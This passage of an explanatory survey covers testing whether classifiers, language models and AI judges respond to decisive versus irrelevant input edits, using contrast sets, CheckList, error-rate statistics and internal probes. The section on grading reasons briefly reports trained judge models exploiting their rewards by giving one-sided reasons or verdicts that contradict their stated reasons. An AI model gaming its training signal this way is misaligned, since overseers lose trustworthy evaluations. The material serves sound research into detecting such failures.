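The researchers then used the reward model to train a language model. They combined it with a second reward, for usefulness, because a very short answer can be correct but unhelpful. The table shows how many answers GPT-4.1 judged entirely correct.

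| Reward used in training | Difficult search queries (94) | Questions from another dataset (100) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48 | 66 |
| Usefulness only | 53 | 76 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

Rewarding correctness alone increased the number of entirely correct answers in the second dataset from 66 to 84, but the average share of correct sentences fell slightly, from 90.8% to 89.5%. With both rewards, that share rose to 94.9%. The method takes a lot of human labour and computing. People had to label more than 93,000 sentences, first for support and then for correctness, and explain each verdict on correctness. The reinforcement learning for the reward model took about a day on 128 specialised processors.

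### Grading the reasons for a verdict

A judge can choose the better answer for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. Two of OpenAI's models, o3-mini and o3, both chose the response that people preferred, but o3-mini gave it credit for a heading that stated the limit, while o3 checked the length.

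Researchers trained judge models to list their reasons before giving a verdict. They scored each list by how well it matched the reasons people had written, but set the score to zero if the verdict was wrong. Compared with training on the verdict alone, this raised the accuracy of their larger judge from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of judging ability. A language model trained with this judge scored 69.1% instead of 62.0% on a creative writing test.

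Training on the verdict alone made the model's reasons worse. Their match with people's reasons fell from 25% to 21%, and the share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, the match rose to 37% and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The improvement was much smaller on a separate set of creative writing tasks, where the match rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

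Rewarding only the reasons created another loophole, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. The method also needs reasons written by people, since even the best models in the study matched only about 40% of them. Wang and colleagues regard this requirement as an obstacle to wider use. Reviewers can write only about the errors they noticed, so a judge trained to reproduce their reasons is not rewarded for finding an error they missed.

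## How can such blind spots be found?

The most direct test is to edit the input in a way that should change the answer and check whether the model's answer changes. Testers also need edits that should not change the answer, because otherwise a model that changes its answer after every edit would get a perfect score.

Ordinary test accuracy can miss excessive invariance because test inputs usually come from the same source as the training inputs and share their gaps. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs used to test whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. In both the training and test sets, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where one sentence follows from the other. A model can therefore treat these words as a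 sign that the answer is no, without comparing the sentences, and lose almost no test accuracy.

Ordinary robustness scores have a different gap because they are based only on irrelevant edits. The classifier described earlier, which never changes its answer, gets a perfect score.

### Contrast sets and directional tests

Gardner and colleagues added edited inputs to ten existing test sets. Researchers who knew each task well made small changes to the original inputs that usually changed the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers wrote the edits without trying them on a model, to avoid targeting one model's peculiarities.

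They also had people answer a sample of the questions for four of the tasks. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Task | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, whole set right | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
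| What follows from a described cause? | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models' scores fell more than people's on every task, so harder questions alone don't explain the drop. A set counts as right only if the model answers the original and every edited version correctly. This is a strict standard for large sets. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently for each version, would get a whole set of four right only about 66% of the time.

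These scores don't measure excessive invariance directly, because a model may respond to an edit with a new wrong answer. Film reviews, however, have only two possible labels and one edit each, so a model that gets the original right and the edited version wrong must have kept its answer. If every edit reversed the label, and the 93.8% score also holds for the reviews the researchers edited, the model kept its answer after about 17% of the edits to reviews it had classified correctly.

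The researchers found a clearer case in a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" describes the demanding. The parser got both versions of such sentences right only 17.3% of the time, although it had scored 95.7% on a standard test. It almost always kept the same structure, whatever came after "with".

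Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000. The grammatical ones took about 15 minutes each.

In the same year, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and tool based on software testing. Testers choose a capability, such as handling negation or names, and apply up to three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses many simple examples with known answers. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of a set of sentences like "I didn't love the food."
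- An invariance test makes an irrelevant edit, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction.

A directional test can reveal excessive invariance only if a model can fail it by ignoring the edit. In one such test, testers change a name in one of two questions that ask the same thing, so that the questions are no longer duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa failed this test 35.1% and 30.1% of the time. A model that always answers "not duplicates" would still pass, so testers should count only the pairs that the model called duplicates before the edit. A model can pass other directional tests by ignoring the edit. For example, when testers add a sentence such as "You are lame." to a message, the model fails only if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

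### A general procedure

The same procedure works for classifiers, language models and judges:

1. With people who know the task, list the features that should decide the answer and some that shouldn't affect it.
2. Choose original inputs and write decisive edits, each changing one feature from the list.
3. Write irrelevant edits to the same inputs, similar in size and made by the same person or program.
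4. Show the pairs to people who don't know which version is the original or what the edit was meant to do. Keep a pair only if they agree on the answers and those answers match the intention.
5. Run the model on every version, and run it on the originals twice.
6. Report the share of decisive edits after which the answer stayed the same (the miss rate) and the share of irrelevant edits after which it changed (the needless-change rate).

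| | Digit classifier | Language model making a diagnosis | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deciding feature** | The shape of the digit | A symptom that separates two diseases | Whether a date is right |
| **Decisive edit** | Redraw a 3 as a 5 | Replace the symptom | Change 1987 to 1887 |
| **Irrelevant edit** | Thicken the lines | Reword the symptom | Reword the sentence but keep the date |
| **Output to compare** | The digit | The diagnosis | The score or verdict |

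Testers should also record whether each new answer is correct. It is simplest to calculate the miss rate only from originals that the model answered correctly.

The irrelevant edits serve as controls, because even trivial changes can affect language models. *perturber* (2026) gives examples in which a typing error or a doubled space changed a model's answer. Without these controls, a tester might think a model understood a changed symptom when it was only reacting to different wording. Running the originals twice shows how often the answer changes without any edit.

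### Comparing two models

In this invented example, two models both score 90% on an ordinary test. Each is then tested on the same 200 decisive and 200 irrelevant edits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after a decisive edit | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| New answer after an irrelevant edit | 8 of 200 (4%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

For a rate p measured on n independent edits, an approximate 95% interval is

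p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Model A's miss rate is therefore 30%, give or take about 6 points, and Model B's is 5%, give or take about 3. Model B clearly misses fewer changes but also has a higher needless-change rate.

Which model is better depends partly on how often decisive changes occur in use. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are decisive. Model A misses 30 of them and reacts to 36 of the 900 irrelevant ones, for 66 errors. Model B misses only 5 but reacts to 225 irrelevant ones, for 230 errors. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, Model B is better only when more than about 46% of changes are decisive. At 10%, it is better only if missing a decisive change is at least 7.6 times as bad as reacting to an irrelevant one.

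If the models output scores, testers can also compare them at the same needless-change rate. They count an answer as changed only if its score moves by more than a threshold, and they raise Model B's threshold until its needless-change rate falls to 4%. This will probably raise its miss rate. If the miss rate rises to 18%, Model B is still better than Model A by 12 points, give or take about 8. If it rises to 40%, Model A is better. Testers should choose the threshold using a separate set of edits, so that they don't fit it to the results they are comparing.

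In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with seven AI judges that assessed whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Decisive edits either widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more confident, for example by removing "may". The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and set their own cutoff so that the judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of irrelevant edits.

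On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them after 31.9% of decisive ones. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of decisive edits. The judges responded to 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that strengthened it, and all seven responded more often to widening. The judges were only roughly matched on irrelevant edits, with some keeping their verdicts after 91% of them and others after 98%. Those nearer 98% could have caught somewhat more decisive edits with a looser cutoff.

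Chen and colleagues go too far in arguing that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. Subtracting the needless-change rate from the share of decisive edits noticed gives zero both for a model that never changes its answer and for one that always does. But this difference doesn't show which fault a model has: it is 66 for Model A and 70 for Model B, though their faults are opposite.

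### How many edits are enough?

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many edits. If testers spread 200 decisive edits evenly over ten features, each feature gets 20, and a measured miss rate of 30% could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Even if a model misses none of the 200 edits, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Small samples can make judges look more different than they are. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 16 records of AI agents at work, altered to break a rule. Three judges were each right on 14 records and Claude Opus 4.5 on 11, so the reported gap of almost 19 percentage points comes from three records.

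Testers also learn less from several edits to the same original than from the same number of edits to different originals, because the model may misread that original every time. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of edits that shared an original sentence. This gave an interval of 5.2 to 18.9 for their 12.1-point gap between the two kinds of edit.

### Generating and checking edits automatically

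In 2020, Gardner and colleagues thought that programs could make irrelevant edits but would struggle with decisive ones, because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. Language models now write both kinds of edit. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 edited sentence pairs that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote. People checked a tenth of them.

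If one model writes the edits, checks them and takes the test, it may have the same blind spot at every step. Chen and colleagues therefore used different model families for the three jobs and had three people decide the correct answers for all 478 edited pairs. The labellers confirmed 246 of the 288 edits intended to be decisive, but only 96 of the 190 intended to be irrelevant.

Many of the failed controls were meant to add harmless padding, but the model had inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. Three revisions of its instructions didn't stop this, but a program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases did.

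Another safeguard is to discard edits that can't be made cleanly. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model can mark an edit as infeasible. A second model judges each rewrite, a third tries once to fix any that fail, and the researchers discard those that fail again.

Long records seem to need more human attention. For three of their four test sets, Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the edits and Gemini 3 Pro check them. Human reviewers accepted the results unchanged. For the agent records, reviewers had to revise 14 of the 16 that were supposed to break a rule. The researchers attribute this mainly to safety restrictions in the model that wrote the edits.

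A program can check where an edit changed a picture. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the object that should change, then requires enough altered pixels inside the outline and few outside it. This shows that the edit stayed in the right place, but somebody still has to confirm what the new picture shows.

Researchers can also test AI evaluators by comparing their reactions to decisive and neutral changes. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) did this for AI systems that write peer reviews. Language models altered 133 published papers to produce 391 copies with faulty reasoning and 540 with neutral changes such as British spelling. In one faulty copy, the claim that a method beat certain rivals became the claim that it "outperforms all existing models". None of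 the AI reviewers reacted significantly more to faulty reasoning than to neutral changes in their comments on soundness, their tone or their scores.

Such a result could mean that the measurements were too crude to detect a reaction. Dycke and Gurevych therefore simulated a reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered its score. Their measurements detected the difference, so the test can detect a strong, consistent reaction. But it might not have distinguished a reviewer that noticed one fault in ten from one that noticed none. The systems were also built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

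### Deleting parts of the input and searching for failures

Deleting part of an input shows whether a model needs that part to give its answer. Input reduction, described earlier, repeats this until only a few words remain. Deletion requires no new content, so a program can do it easily. But it doesn't show how the model would respond if the deleted part said something else. As in earlier examples, the remaining text may also have no correct answer, or it may repeat the deleted information, in which case an unchanged answer is reasonable.

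Search methods look for an altered input that leaves the output unchanged. Level Set Traversal and metamer generation do this for images, and the search that replaced names in questions did it for text. A search can reveal a blind spot that nobody had thought to list. However, it succeeds if any one of its many attempts works, so its success rate can't be compared with a miss rate on edits that people chose in advance. A failed search doesn't prove that a model has no blind spots, because a better search might find one.

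### Is the information missing or unused?

The tests above show a model's answers but not whether it represents the change internally. To investigate this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's internal values.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models 1,200 logic problems, each with premises and a proposed conclusion. Half of the conclusions were valid, and a single change of meaning had made the other half invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, answered that all 1,200 were valid, so the decisive edits never changed its answer.

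A probe could nevertheless distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, even for logical structures that were not in its training data. Its AUC was 0.964, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a 96.4% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then looked at the model's logits for "yes" and "no". The difference between them, called the margin, had an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the output. But "yes" always had the higher logit. Raising the threshold for a "yes" answer from a margin of 0 to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect.

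Comparing the probe with the margin helps to identify the cause when a model's answers are no better than guessing:

| AUC of the probe | AUC of the margin | Likely explanation | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The information reaches the output, but the cutoff is wrong | Moving the cutoff |
| High | Near 0.5 | The information is present but doesn't reach the output | Using or changing the internal values |
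| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The probe finds no usable information | A more capable model |

The last case appeared in a test of following directions on a grid. For routes of four to six steps, the AUC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the margin. These scores don't prove that the information was absent, because the probes could use only weighted sums of a model's internal values.

For Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's on the logic problems. The probe therefore detected little information that was missing from these larger models' outputs, though the tasks were artificial and the study included no model above 8 billion parameters.

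A successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to classify whether one sentence followed from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help. A probe could still distinguish past from present with up to about 83% accuracy, almost the same as for models trained on mixed tenses.

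A better way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether the model's answers change. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT's internal values and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common answer, then measured how well BERT could still identify the words in a sentence. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

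| Information removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a phrase begins | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe had identified with 85% accuracy where phrases begin, yet removing that information did no harm. Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so that information did matter. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical roles matter too, but the evidence is weaker because random removal was almost as harmful. The random removal deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions, leaving little information of any kind.

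In these tests, BERT's input included the words it had to identify. When those words were hidden, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. A model can therefore make some use of information in one setting that it doesn't use in another.

Steering, described earlier, is another way to test whether a model uses a variable. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining reading and steering gives a stronger test than either alone.

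Probes also need to be tested with paired edits, because they can pick up the wrong feature. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. For one model, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" scores of equally accurate probes by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. A tester relying on such a probe might conclude that the model had registered a change in service when only the opinion of the food had changed. Training the probes on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated removed most of this effect.

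Comparing internal values without a probe has a similar problem. According to *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewrites that kept the meaning sometimes shifted a model's internal values more than edits that changed the meaning.

### Wrong labels

If some "decisive" edits don't really alter the correct answer, even a perfect model will seem to miss them. The size of the error is easy to estimate. Let v be the share of decisive edits that are valid, t the true miss rate, and s the share of invalid edits after which the model keeps its answer. Then

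observed miss rate = v × t + (1 − v) × s

Suppose 90% of Model A's decisive edits were valid. The model kept its answer after 96% of irrelevant edits, so s should be about 0.96. The true miss rate would then be (0.30 − 0.096) / 0.9, or about 23%, compared with the observed 30%.

An error rate of 10% is realistic. When people checked 92 faulty papers from Dycke and Gurevych's study, they judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness. This figure is itself uncertain, because their agreement on this question was only 0.20, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

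Wrong labels are also a problem in tests that use irrelevant edits. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes 561,297 automatic tests of whether models' answers to related inputs have the expected relationship, such as staying the same after a paraphrase. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives an average failure rate of 18%, but some of these failures are false alarms caused by ambiguous language.

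In medicine, changing a patient's gender can change which diseases are likely. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) therefore keeps only cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the edit. The models' accuracy still fell, usually by almost as much as without this filter. But the filter may also remove the borderline cases in which people most need a careful model.

### Telltale signs and planted errors

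An edit can leave clues that let a model respond correctly for the wrong reason. Villuri and colleagues tested for this by removing the premises from their logic problems. That made it impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed, but a probe still had an AUC of 0.817. The AUC was highest for negated conclusions, at 0.933, probably because many sounded implausible. For edits that only swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Role swaps were therefore a much better test of whether the model had used the premises.

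Existing tests contain such clues too. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer in each pair from features such as length and punctuation. On four public test sets, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. The designers had required the preferred answer to be no longer than the other, which reversed the usual advantage of long answers instead of removing it.

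Testers can check whether editing leaves clues by training a simple program to tell edited inputs from originals. They can also repeat the test with another editor. *FREAK* (2026) reports that when two other image editors were used for a set of altered pictures, 80% to 87% of the models' answers stayed the same and overall accuracy changed little.

Planted errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones, as the factuality test in RewardBench 2 suggested, so a low miss rate on them is weak evidence that a model will catch real mistakes. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer that misses planted flaws will also miss real ones. This is plausible if the planted flaws are at least as obvious as the real ones, but a single altered claim in a long paper may be harder to spot than many real flaws. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by including real mistakes that people found and corrected,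 although this leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Leaked tests and features nobody listed

Once a test is public, its edits can end up in a model's training data. The model may then learn those particular edits, or that type of edit, without becoming more sensitive in general. Gardner and colleagues did not provide contrast sets for training because a model could learn new shortcuts from them. Automatic editing lets testers make new pairs from documents written after the model's training ended. Testers can also keep some types of edit private and check whether improvement on the public types carries over to the private ones.

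No procedure can test features that are missing from its list of features to change. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list of capabilities as a starting point, and Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near a given input but not that it is right. A model may detect every changed date and name in a test but fail to detect a changed unit of measurement, and the test won't reveal this if nobody edited a unit.

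Testers can extend the list by asking people from different parts of the field to write their own lists independently, examining failures that users report, and using deletion or search to find parts of the input that the model seems to ignore. Each suspected blind spot then needs its own set of paired edits, because a single example doesn't show how often the model fails.
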